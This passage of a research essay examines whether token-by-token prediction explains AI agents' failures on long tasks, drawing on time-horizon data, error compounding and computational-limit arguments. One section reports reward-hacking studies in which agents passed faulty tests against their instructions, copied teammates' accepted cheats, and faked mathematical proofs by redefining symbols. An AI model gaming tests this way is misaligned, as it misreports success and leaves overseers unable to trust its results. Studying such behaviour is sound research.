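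The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the human completion times and found that a systematic error in them could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

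The increase from 59 minutes to a 40-hour week is about fortyfold in less than two years, though that figure is rough because the task suite changed. LeCun's formula allows this, since a model with a small enough e can complete a task of any given length. If we apply the formula to these tasks, e has fallen by a factor of about forty. LeCun was right that developers can't get e to zero, but by saying "doomed" he suggested that they also couldn't get it low enough for models to be useful on long tasks.

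### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a version of the compounding argument that uses METR's data. He borrowed the hazard rate from survival analysis, the statistical study of how long things last before they fail. The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next moment, given no failure so far. Ord suggested that each agent has a roughly constant hazard rate for every minute a person would need for the task.

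Radioactive atoms decay in this way, and so Ord calls an agent's 50% horizon its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. More generally, the length of task that an agent can complete with probability p is

T(p) = T(50%) × ln p / ln 0.5

The 80% horizon should therefore be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted ratio, given the noise in the data.

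Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one subtask means failing the whole task, and that agents were "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". This is LeCun's argument, with the minutes a human would need for the task in place of tokens. Ord was much more cautious than LeCun, and offered it as a simple starting point that further data might overturn.

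GPT-5 fits the constant hazard less well. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5 as 25 minutes, but a constant hazard would make it 44 minutes. This is only weak evidence about the shape of the curve, because METR chose the curve's form in advance and calculates both the 50% and 80% horizons from it.

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter to Ord's model:

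P(success on a task of length t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here, s sets the overall scale. The hazard is constant if the shape k is 1, rises during the task if k is above 1, as for a machine part that wears out, and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model. For people attempting the same tasks, k was about 0.37.

This changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he wrote that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life" and that their hazard falls as the task goes on. He put the typical shape for agents at about 0.6.

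A falling hazard sounds like good news, and for very long tasks it is. Take an agent with a 10-hour horizon and give it a 40-hour task. Under a constant hazard it succeeds 6% of the time, but with a shape of 0.6 it succeeds 20% of the time. On short tasks the difference goes the other way. Two curves that both pass through 50% at 10 hours can disagree enormously about how long a task can be if the agent must almost never fail:

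| Required success rate | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, Weibull with shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 91 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | half a minute |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | under a second |

A programmer might fix a small bug in nine minutes, or perhaps rename a variable in half a minute. A company that needs 99% reliability would therefore want to know which column is right, but we can't tell from METR's data. Ord says the log-logistic curve, the type METR uses, fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. He calls these horizons "deeply uncertain".

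METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones. A few faulty tests would also ruin the measurement. If one task in fifty had a broken scoring script, a perfect agent would score 98%.

### Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty

All these curves are based on different tasks at different lengths. METR found that agents succeed on a larger share of one-hour tasks than eight-hour tasks, but it did not measure how an agent's hazard changes during a single eight-hour task. To conclude from these success rates that the hazard falls "as the task goes on", we have to assume that tasks of the same length are about equally hard.

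GPT-5's chance of success clearly differs between tasks of similar length. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, where GPT-5 succeeds roughly half the time. GPT-5 solved about a third of these tasks on every attempt and never solved about another third, so its results varied only on the remaining third. If each attempt were a coin flip, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only 3% of the time, but for GPT-5 this happened on about two thirds of the tasks. GPT-5 therefore behaves more like the steady agent described in the first section than the erratic one.

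A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make a constant hazard look like a falling one. For example, an agent might face two kinds of task, equally common at every length, and have a constant hazard on each, with a half-life of 20 hours on the easy kind and one hour on the hard kind. Its average success rate would be 73% on one-hour tasks, 47% on four-hour tasks and 38% on eight-hour tasks. In relative terms, success drops by 27% over the first hour but by only about 5% per hour between four and eight hours. This happens because the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks that last four hours or more, so almost all its successes at those lengths are on easy ones, not because it becomes more careful as it works.

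Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026) proved it in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Zhao shows that any of METR's log-logistic curves with a slope β of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, or even from tasks whose hazard rises from start to finish. The curve implies that the within-task shape k is at least β, but it sets no upper limit on k, and measuring the curve more precisely wouldn't provide one. Hamilton's shapes below 1 are therefore compatible with agents that get steadily worse during every task.

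### Running the same task twice

Zhao's solution is to use repeated runs, which METR already has. Suppose the agent in the example attempts every four-hour task twice. Both attempts succeed on 76% of the easy tasks and 0.4% of the hard ones, or 38% on average. This matches its success rate on single eight-hour tasks because, under a constant hazard, getting through four hours twice is exactly as likely as getting through eight hours once, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks.

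Two four-hour runs are safer than one eight-hour run if the hazard rises during a task, because neither reaches the later hours when failure is more likely, but the single long run is safer if the hazard falls. In general, two runs of length t both succeed as often as one run of length 2^(1/k) × t. That is twice the length when k = 1, 1.4 times when k = 2, and 3.2 times when k = 0.6. Comparing pass^2, the rate at which two runs both succeed, with the ordinary success curve therefore gives an estimate of k that differences between tasks don't distort.

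Zhao applied this to two public releases of METR's data, an older one with 170 tasks and a newer one with 228. No model's 95% interval showed a hazard that falls within a task. In the older release, the intervals pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models, including o3 and GPT-5. In the newer release, they did so for only three of the five leading models that Zhao could test in the same way. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had completed while being timed, the intervals didn't point to a rising hazard for any of the ten leading models. I read this as no sign of a falling hazard and a weak, inconsistent sign of a rising one.

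Other researchers' figures support the same conclusion. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon for succeeding on all four runs is about 2.3 times shorter than that for one run. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter, and a falling hazard would make it more than four times shorter.

Zhao stresses that the method depends on assumptions that can't be verified with METR's data. Runs of the same task must be independent, apart from the difficulty they share. If a server fault spoils two runs at once, they agree for a reason unrelated to the task, and the hazard appears to rise more than it does. Zhao guards against this by comparing runs that METR started at different times. The mix of easy and hard tasks must also stay the same at every length, and METR must not have repeated some tasks more often because of their results.

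Even if all of that holds, calling the result a hazard *within* a task also assumes that an eight-hour task is like a four-hour task that goes on for longer. An eight-hour task might instead involve a harder idea from the first minute. Success rates would then fall faster than human completion times rise, and the data would look just as they do when errors accumulate. To separate these explanations, someone would have to give agents the same task cut off at several lengths and run each version many times.

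The differences between tasks matter to a company using agents whether or not the hazard changes during a task. In the example with two kinds of task, the agent is 99% reliable on easy tasks of up to 17 minutes. If the company can't tell easy tasks from hard ones, it can count on 99% reliability only for tasks of less than two minutes.

### Would a person do any better?

The agents METR has measured succeed less often on longer tasks, so LeCun's prediction holds in that sense. But the formula (1 − e)ⁿ isn't specific to language models. A clerk who makes a slip in 1% of additions and never checks them has the same 0.004% chance of getting 1,000 additions right. Both clerks and agents get better results when a check exposes their mistakes, such as a second total for the clerk or a failing test for the agent.

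The people in METR's study also succeeded less often on longer tasks. On Ord's reading of the data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and a little over 20% of the time at 12 hours, whereas a constant hazard would have left them at 6%. Someone who knew only that agents sometimes make mistakes, and nothing about next-token prediction, would also have predicted a decline.

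The output reading would gain support if each extra minute of work added the same risk of failure. An agent that succeeds on 95% of three-minute tasks would then succeed on only 60% of thirty-minute ones. The evidence is mostly against this. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for them than 2-minute tasks. Beyond half an hour, difficulty does rise steadily with length.

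The kind of work also matters a great deal. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing a new test for AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would exaggerate the gap. Still, a constant risk of error per token doesn't explain why an hour of messy research is so much harder for models than an hour of well-specified programming.

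The formula can still fit the pattern METR saw with GPT-5, in which most tasks either always succeed or always fail, if e varies from task to task. Over 1,000 steps, an e of 0.01% gives a 90% chance of success, and an e of 1% gives almost none. But then we have to explain why e is a hundred times higher on one task than on another. Producing output one token at a time doesn't explain the difference, because the model does that on both tasks.

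In these data, agents and people differ only in the shape of the decline, which is about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. Ord thinks this gap is important, and a possible explanation is that people are better at catching their own mistakes. But Zhao's argument applies here too, because the human curve combines people of different abilities, which would flatten it even if none of them corrected their mistakes. A more direct test of how agents handle mistakes is to insert errors into their work and watch what they do next.

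## Does a model that has made mistakes make more of them?

A model trained to continue text seems likely to follow errors with more errors. If someone got four of the first ten sums wrong on a worksheet of 50, we would expect more wrong answers in the rest, because the first ten are evidence of how good that person is at sums. A language model continuing the worksheet might likewise give wrong answers to sums it can do, even if the earlier mistakes were its own.

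Bayes' rule shows how large the effect could be. In a made-up example, 90% of worksheets come from careful people, who get 1% of sums wrong, and 10% come from careless people, who get 30% wrong. The chance that the first sum on a worksheet is wrong is 3.9%. If it is wrong, the chance that the second is wrong rises to 23%, and if both are wrong, the chance for the third is almost 30%. A model that matched these probabilities perfectly would make mistakes in the same pattern, so training it longer on the same worksheets wouldn't remove the effect.

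In this prediction, "next-token predictor" refers to the training objective. The prediction is also more pessimistic than LeCun's formula, in which the error rate stays constant.

### Learning from demonstrations

Robotics researchers reached a similar prediction by different reasoning. A program that learns to drive by copying a good driver sees only examples of a car in the middle of the road. If it drifts towards the verge, it has no examples to copy, so it is likely to make another mistake. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the number of mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. A learner that errs with probability ε in situations the expert encounters can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps.

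The square comes from the worst case, in which the learner gets every step wrong after its first mistake. A longer task gives it more chances to make that first mistake and more steps to get wrong afterwards. If ε is 0.1%, such a learner makes about 5 mistakes on average in 100 steps and about 19 in 200. A learner that recovered immediately would average 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps and 0.2 in 200.

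Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner drives some of the time, the expert says what they would have done in each situation the learner reaches, and the learner trains on those answers too. If the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps, the expected loss grows only in proportion to T.

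The language-model version of this problem is called exposure bias. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, pointed out that a model trains on real text but has to continue its own output when it is used, so they expected errors to "quickly accumulate". Their remedy was to train the model on its own text with reinforcement learning, rewarding text that resembled a human-written reference.

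Exposure bias and the worksheet argument both predict that a model that has made mistakes will make more, but for nearly opposite reasons. Under exposure bias, the model does badly because its training data contained no text like its own mistakes. The worksheet argument assumes that the data contained plenty of such text, and that the model makes more mistakes because that is how such text usually continues. Since the internet is full of mistakes, the problem described by exposure bias seems less likely for a large language model.

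An early test found little sign that a model's mistakes lead to more mistakes. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a model on Wikipedia and had it continue either real passages or passages it had written itself. Its continuations of real passages scored at most about 1% better, and the gap didn't grow noticeably as the passages got longer. The model also produced fairly good text after passages whose words the team had shuffled. But the scores measured how closely the writing resembled Wikipedia's, not whether it was true, so a fluent article with false dates could still score well.

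The theory has also become less pessimistic since 2010. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that with the cross-entropy loss used to train language models, the gap between the learner's score and the expert's need not grow with the length of the task, provided the score for the whole task stays on a fixed scale. This result requires a model that can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proved that when a model can't do this, errors can grow with length, and that no training loss that adds up a penalty for each token can rule this out.

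Even the optimistic theorem doesn't rule out the worksheet problem. It guarantees only that a learner does about as well as the expert it imitates, and here the "expert" is everyone whose worksheets the model was trained on.

### Planting errors in a running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common words a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and reports the new total. If the user names "alarm" (88) and then "coach" (−31), the right answers are 88 and 57. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning, because the prompt gives the numbers and the user chooses the words.

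The team counted a turn as correct if the model had added correctly to its own previous total, so one early mistake didn't make every later turn count as wrong.

They first tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out any working. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which a constant error rate can't explain.

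Models often do worse with longer transcripts, so length alone might have caused the decline. To test this, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was still lower than at the first turn, so length did matter. But accuracy fell further as they planted more errors in transcripts of the same length, an effect they call self-conditioning.

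Larger models lost less accuracy as tasks got longer. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when their history was correct. Their accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors in the history rose.

This is good evidence for the training-objective view. Thinking of the model as an imperfect problem solver would lead us to expect mistakes, but it gives us no particular reason to expect an old wrong total to make the next addition harder. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning happens because a model picks up the pattern in its own errors with the same ability that lets it learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

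*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found something similar in long written answers. Changing how much of a model's earlier answer was correct changed how much of the rest was correct, independently of length. The overall share of errors mattered about twice as much as whether the last ten items were right. We would expect this from the worksheet argument, because the whole record is better evidence about the writer than the last few lines are.

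The speed of the decline depends heavily on the task. Sinha and colleagues found that models could look up numbers or add two numbers almost perfectly, but got worse when they had to do both and keep a total. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models of the same Qwen3 family kept an accurate count when they only had to add one each time. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model that computed MD5, a standard algorithm for fingerprinting files, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. It was reliable only when it took a majority vote over several attempts at the basic operations.

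Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks, using another team's notes on failed agent runs. They estimate that agents repeated earlier mistakes until they failed the task in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of research questions, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. In one WebShop run, the agent got stuck rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

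These percentages are much weaker evidence than the planted errors, because an agent that doesn't understand the shop's search box will fail with it ten times in a row even if no failure causes the next. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that it's hard even to tell which steps are correct in such tasks.

### Why did the thinking models escape?

When Sinha and colleagues turned on thinking in the Qwen3 models, however, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same no matter how many errors the team planted, even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models had learned through reinforcement learning to write a chain of thought before each answer.

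Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for why thinking models resist the influence of their own mistakes. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get the task right instead of continuing the text in front of them, in which case the resistance should hold wherever a thinking model is used. Or it may arise because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so that the model approaches each turn afresh. The resistance would then depend on what the surrounding program leaves in the transcript.

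To separate these explanations, someone would have to vary the training and the deletion independently. The experiments so far fill only two of the four combinations:

| | Earlier working deleted | Earlier working kept |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained by reinforcement learning to think | No self-conditioning (Qwen3) | Not tested |
| Model only told to think step by step | Model stops writing any working | Self-conditioning (Gemma3) |

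The most informative missing test, in the top right, would be to give a thinking model a history that includes flawed working as well as wrong totals and see whether its accuracy falls.

Some other evidence favours deletion. The thinking models never referred back to their earlier answers in their working, so the planted errors had little chance to mislead them. For models without thinking, showing only the most recent turns also reduced self-conditioning. *LEAD* (2026) adds that shortening the context isn't enough on long puzzles, and that models become reliable mainly when each step is kept separate from the others.

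A running total is unusually easy to protect in this way, because the user's messages still contain every word and the model can recompute the total from them. But a coding agent in its third hour can't ignore its earlier work, because that work is the program it is editing.

Thinking models do worse when their prompt includes a wrong solution to the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 such models one or two incorrect drafts from real attempts and told them to check each draft before solving the problem. On ten hard questions from a 2024 mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 65% with no draft to 41% with one and 30% with two. GPT-5's accuracy fell much less, from 89% to 88% and then 86%. Telling models that the draft was wrong didn't remove the effect on most tasks. In a number puzzle where the team could compare the structure of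 solutions, models' attempts were more similar to the wrong draft when they had been shown it.

These results are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning makes a model immune to errors in its context, since Qwen3 is the family that ignored wrong totals. But a wrong draft is more persuasive than a wrong total because it contains an argument. People also remain influenced by a number or idea after learning it is wrong, which psychologists call anchoring. No one has compared people and models on the same drafts.

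Asking models to check themselves didn't reliably help with the running total either. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checking used up their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

Cheng and colleagues had more success with training. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, on examples of finding a fault in a draft and then solving the problem from the beginning. On the same ten questions, its accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 18% to 41%, compared with 52% when it had no draft. The gains on three other competitions were only 2 to 7 points, and the model became worse at using correct drafts. This fine-tuning was ordinary next-token prediction. How a model treats an error therefore depends partly on what usually follows errors in its training text, which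 developers can change.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent's context often contains other agents' work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on what happens when some of that work is dishonest. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment before running it.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for instance by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

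Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

One explanation is that the agents were continuing the text in their context, as with the running total. Another is that they were inferring what the system allows. Vaid's other conditions, which come from several experiments with the same model, help to tell these apart:

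| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| An empty record, and a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
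| Six honest teammates whose code had all failed | 14% |

Text continuation can't be the whole explanation, because the sentence about acceptance raised cheating from 6% to 44% when there was no cheat to imitate. The last row is even harder to explain as continuation. These agents saw only six honest failures, so continuing the pattern would have meant failing honestly again. Yet 14% of them cheated, compared with almost none of the agents that saw an empty record in the same experiment. They had probably worked out from the failures that honest code couldn't pass.

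Permission can't be the whole explanation either. A third of the agents cheated after the AI reviewer rejected another agent's cheat, and most did when an automatic label marked the cheat as rejected. If a cheat influenced other agents only by showing what was allowed, a rejected one should have had no effect or put them off.

Vaid suggests that agents also learned a method from the cheat, since it showed working code that passed. This could explain the result in the rejected condition without any tendency to continue the text. The study can't separate these explanations, because every agent that saw the method also saw a precedent for using it. Describing the trick in the instructions, as an example of what not to do, would show agents the method without the precedent.

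After seeing a cheat presented as their own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated, compared with all 84 when it was presented as a teammate's. This suggests that the cheating was not mainly self-conditioning, since an agent's own earlier cheat should then influence it at least as much as a teammate's.

The transcript did matter when agents moved on to a new problem. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new session therefore removed most of the effect, much as hiding old turns did with the running total. However, in networks of 256 agents, where Vaid marked nothing as accepted, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated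 on the second.

GPT-5.6 Luna reasons before it acts, but that didn't protect it. If outcome training makes a model aim at success instead of continuing its context, the training should help the model ignore a wrong total. It may not help when cheating is the only way to pass the test.

Cheating has also spread among agents without anyone planting it. Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 open mathematical problems, with a library that shared every accepted proof. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent found it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. Soon the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems, and other agents found the fraudulent proofs while looking for good techniques in the library. Import AI (2026) quotes DeepMind's account that some agents were reluctant at first but then adopted the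 exploit because of "competitive pressure". There was no comparison group without the library, so this case doesn't show what caused the cheating to spread.

We don't need the next-token description to expect any of this from a group of workers, because psychologists have long found that people break a rule more readily when they see others break it with approval. We also can't use the description to predict which models will copy a cheat. Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested showed the effect, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. It too began as a next-token predictor, so the difference probably comes from later training. A company can't simply rely on the brand either, because in another study that Vaid cites, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

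## Does token-by-token computation rule out hard tasks?

Even an agent that never made a slip would fail at a task that needs more computation than it can do. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models*, argue that many ordinary tasks need more than agents can do, and that one agent can't check another's work on them either. Their argument relies on the output reading of "next-token predictor" and on the limited computation a model does for each token.

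### The theorem

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that turn each token into a list of d numbers and compare the tokens with one another. Comparing N tokens takes about N² × d operations, whatever the text is about. Sikka and Sikka counted 109,243,372,873 operations when a small Llama model read a 17-token request to explain renewable energy, and the same number when it read a 17-token algebra puzzle. Most of those operations came from multiplying by the model's three billion parameters. The formula leaves out these multiplications because the comparisons take more operations than they do in very long texts.

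Sikka and Sikka argue that a model can't correctly carry out a task that needs more than N² × d operations. To show that such tasks exist, they use the time-hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965. According to this theorem, enough extra time lets a computer solve some problems that it otherwise couldn't. They conclude that a model or agent "will unavoidably hallucinate" if a prompt of N tokens contains a task of size n, where n is smaller than N, that takes n³ steps or more.

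A second agent has the same limit, so they say it can't verify the first one's answer. Their example is a salesperson who must visit 20 cities and return home by the shortest route. Without shortcuts or approximations, an agent can confirm that a proposed route is the shortest only by comparing it with all 19!/2 possible routes, or about 6 × 10¹⁶.

The comparison between n³ and N² is already a problem for another of the paper's examples, multiplying two n × n matrices. The usual method takes n³ multiplications, but a prompt containing both matrices has 2n² numbers, so N² is at least 4n⁴. For 100 × 100 matrices, the task takes a million multiplications, and N² is at least 400 million. A model may well get the product wrong, but not because it has too few operations.

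The paper also uses "hallucinate" unusually broadly, counting even a correct answer as a hallucination if the model didn't do the full computation. The time-hierarchy theorem guarantees only that a program with too little time fails on some inputs, so it could still be right on most of them.

### Writing more tokens means more computation

A bigger problem with the formula is that N² × d approximates only the computation needed to read the prompt and produce one token. If the model then writes T tokens of working, the total is about (N + T)² × d. With a 100-token prompt, 10,000 tokens of working increase the computation about ten-thousandfold.

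Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, studied how generating intermediate tokens extends what a transformer can compute. A single pass through the network can include billions of operations, but most happen in parallel, and the fixed number of layers limits how many can happen in sequence. Suppose someone shuffles five cups by swapping two at a time, and the model has to give the final order. Under standard conjectures, no transformer can do this in a single pass for arbitrarily long lists of swaps. If the model writes down the order after each swap, it only has to work out one swap at a time.

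| Tokens of working, for an input of length n | What an idealised transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that shallow parallel circuits can solve |
| About log n | Slightly more at most |
| About n | Anything that means tracking a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by producing one token for each of the machine's steps. Each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved, and the network uses these records to find what is at the machine's current position. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) summarizes the result that transformers can imitate any Turing machine if they can produce an unlimited number of intermediate tokens.

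These results show what the network could do with some setting of its parameters, but training may not find that setting. The idealised network also has unlimited context. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, used the time-hierarchy theorem to show that raising any token limit r to r^1.01, where r is at least the length of the input, lets transformers solve problems that they couldn't solve before. So Sikka and Sikka are right that any such limit on tokens leaves some problems out of reach, but the limit isn't N² × d.

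Writing out intermediate steps can also make up for a short memory. In *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws*, Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues (2026) invented languages whose texts are generated from family trees. In one language, every member of the tree has a colour that differs from its parent's, and only the youngest generation's colours appear in the text. A text is valid if some colouring of the whole tree could have produced it. The team trained small transformers on texts 4,096 colours long. Models that could see only a short stretch of recent text almost never wrote a valid one, but those that also kept notes on the hidden ancestors almost always did.

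In theory, a model without notes must see a stretch of text that grows in proportion to the length of the whole, while notes need only grow with the logarithm of that length. The team put the right notes into the training data, so we don't know whether a model would learn to write them on its own. But a coding agent that replaces a long transcript with a summary depends on something similar.

### Are reasoning budgets too small?

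Sikka and Sikka give two reasons for doubting that reasoning models are exempt from their theorem. One is that the model still produces each token with the same limited operation, and a single step of the task may need more computation than that operation can do. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction avoids this problem by breaking any computation into steps small enough for the operation.

Their other, stronger reason is that models may write far fewer tokens of reasoning than many tasks require. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that, for one idealised type of transformer, the number of reasoning tokens needed for multiplication grows at least in proportion to the length of the input. Some tasks therefore require a minimum number of reasoning tokens, and a company that caps a model's reasoning to save money could set the cap below that minimum.

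Comparing all 6 × 10¹⁶ of the salesperson's routes is beyond any reasoning budget, and would take an ordinary program about two years at a billion routes a second. The Held–Karp algorithm, from 1962, finds the exact shortest route in far fewer steps, about 20² × 2²⁰, or 420 million, for 20 cities. A laptop can do that in seconds. It is still far too many steps for a chain of thought, but an agent can write the algorithm in a few dozen lines of code and run it.

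A second agent can check the first one's route by using the same program to find the shortest route and comparing their lengths. So checking the route can't be much harder than finding the shortest one, although Sikka and Sikka say that verifying an answer is often harder than finding it. Verifying is often much easier. Checking an answer to the factoring problem from the first section, for instance, takes one multiplication.

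Sikka and Sikka do accept that "composite systems" may get around the limits, and that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". In accepting this, they concede most of what matters for agents, because an agent that writes and runs programs is a composite system. Yet they explicitly include agents in their theorem.

### The Towers of Hanoi

Sikka and Sikka cite Apple researchers' experiment with the Towers of Hanoi as evidence that reasoning models hit a limit. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten.

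*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, asking them to write out every move. The models did well with a few disks, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight and soon reached zero. Near that point they also started using fewer tokens to reason, though they had plenty left. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt made almost no difference.

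*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, objected that models sometimes cut their answers short on purpose. One stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long". It also objected that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that Apple had scored the models as failing them. In a preliminary test with few trials, Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the 32,767-move solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

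Apple's team then removed the impossible puzzles but kept its conclusion. Models also failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, their first wrong move typically came around move 40, which a deliberate decision to stop early wouldn't explain. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Hanoi test with a budget of 30,000 tokens, and no answer ran out of tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the token limit.

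Apple's team was therefore right that these models, all from early 2025, couldn't reliably carry out a long procedure by hand. But this doesn't support Sikka and Sikka's argument, because the models had enough computation and still made mistakes, much like the models that lost track of a running total. The number of moves grows exponentially with the number of disks, but each move is easy, and eight disks need only 255 moves. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the answer takes about 2,550 tokens, and most of the models could use up to 64,000.

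Shojaee and colleagues wanted to study reasoning, so they reasonably didn't let the models write programs, just as a teacher might ban software from a calculus exam. But someone who wants an agent to solve the puzzle would be happy with Lawsen's program.

### A million moves without an error

Later in 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without letting the model run code. Their paper, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering. Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the new position.

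The model got roughly one move in a thousand wrong, so a single run through the puzzle would have had practically no chance. The team therefore sampled several answers for each move and accepted the first to get three votes ahead of any other. They threw out answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were more often wrong. If a single answer is right with probability p, and the wrong answers all agree with one another, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right move with probability

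p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³)

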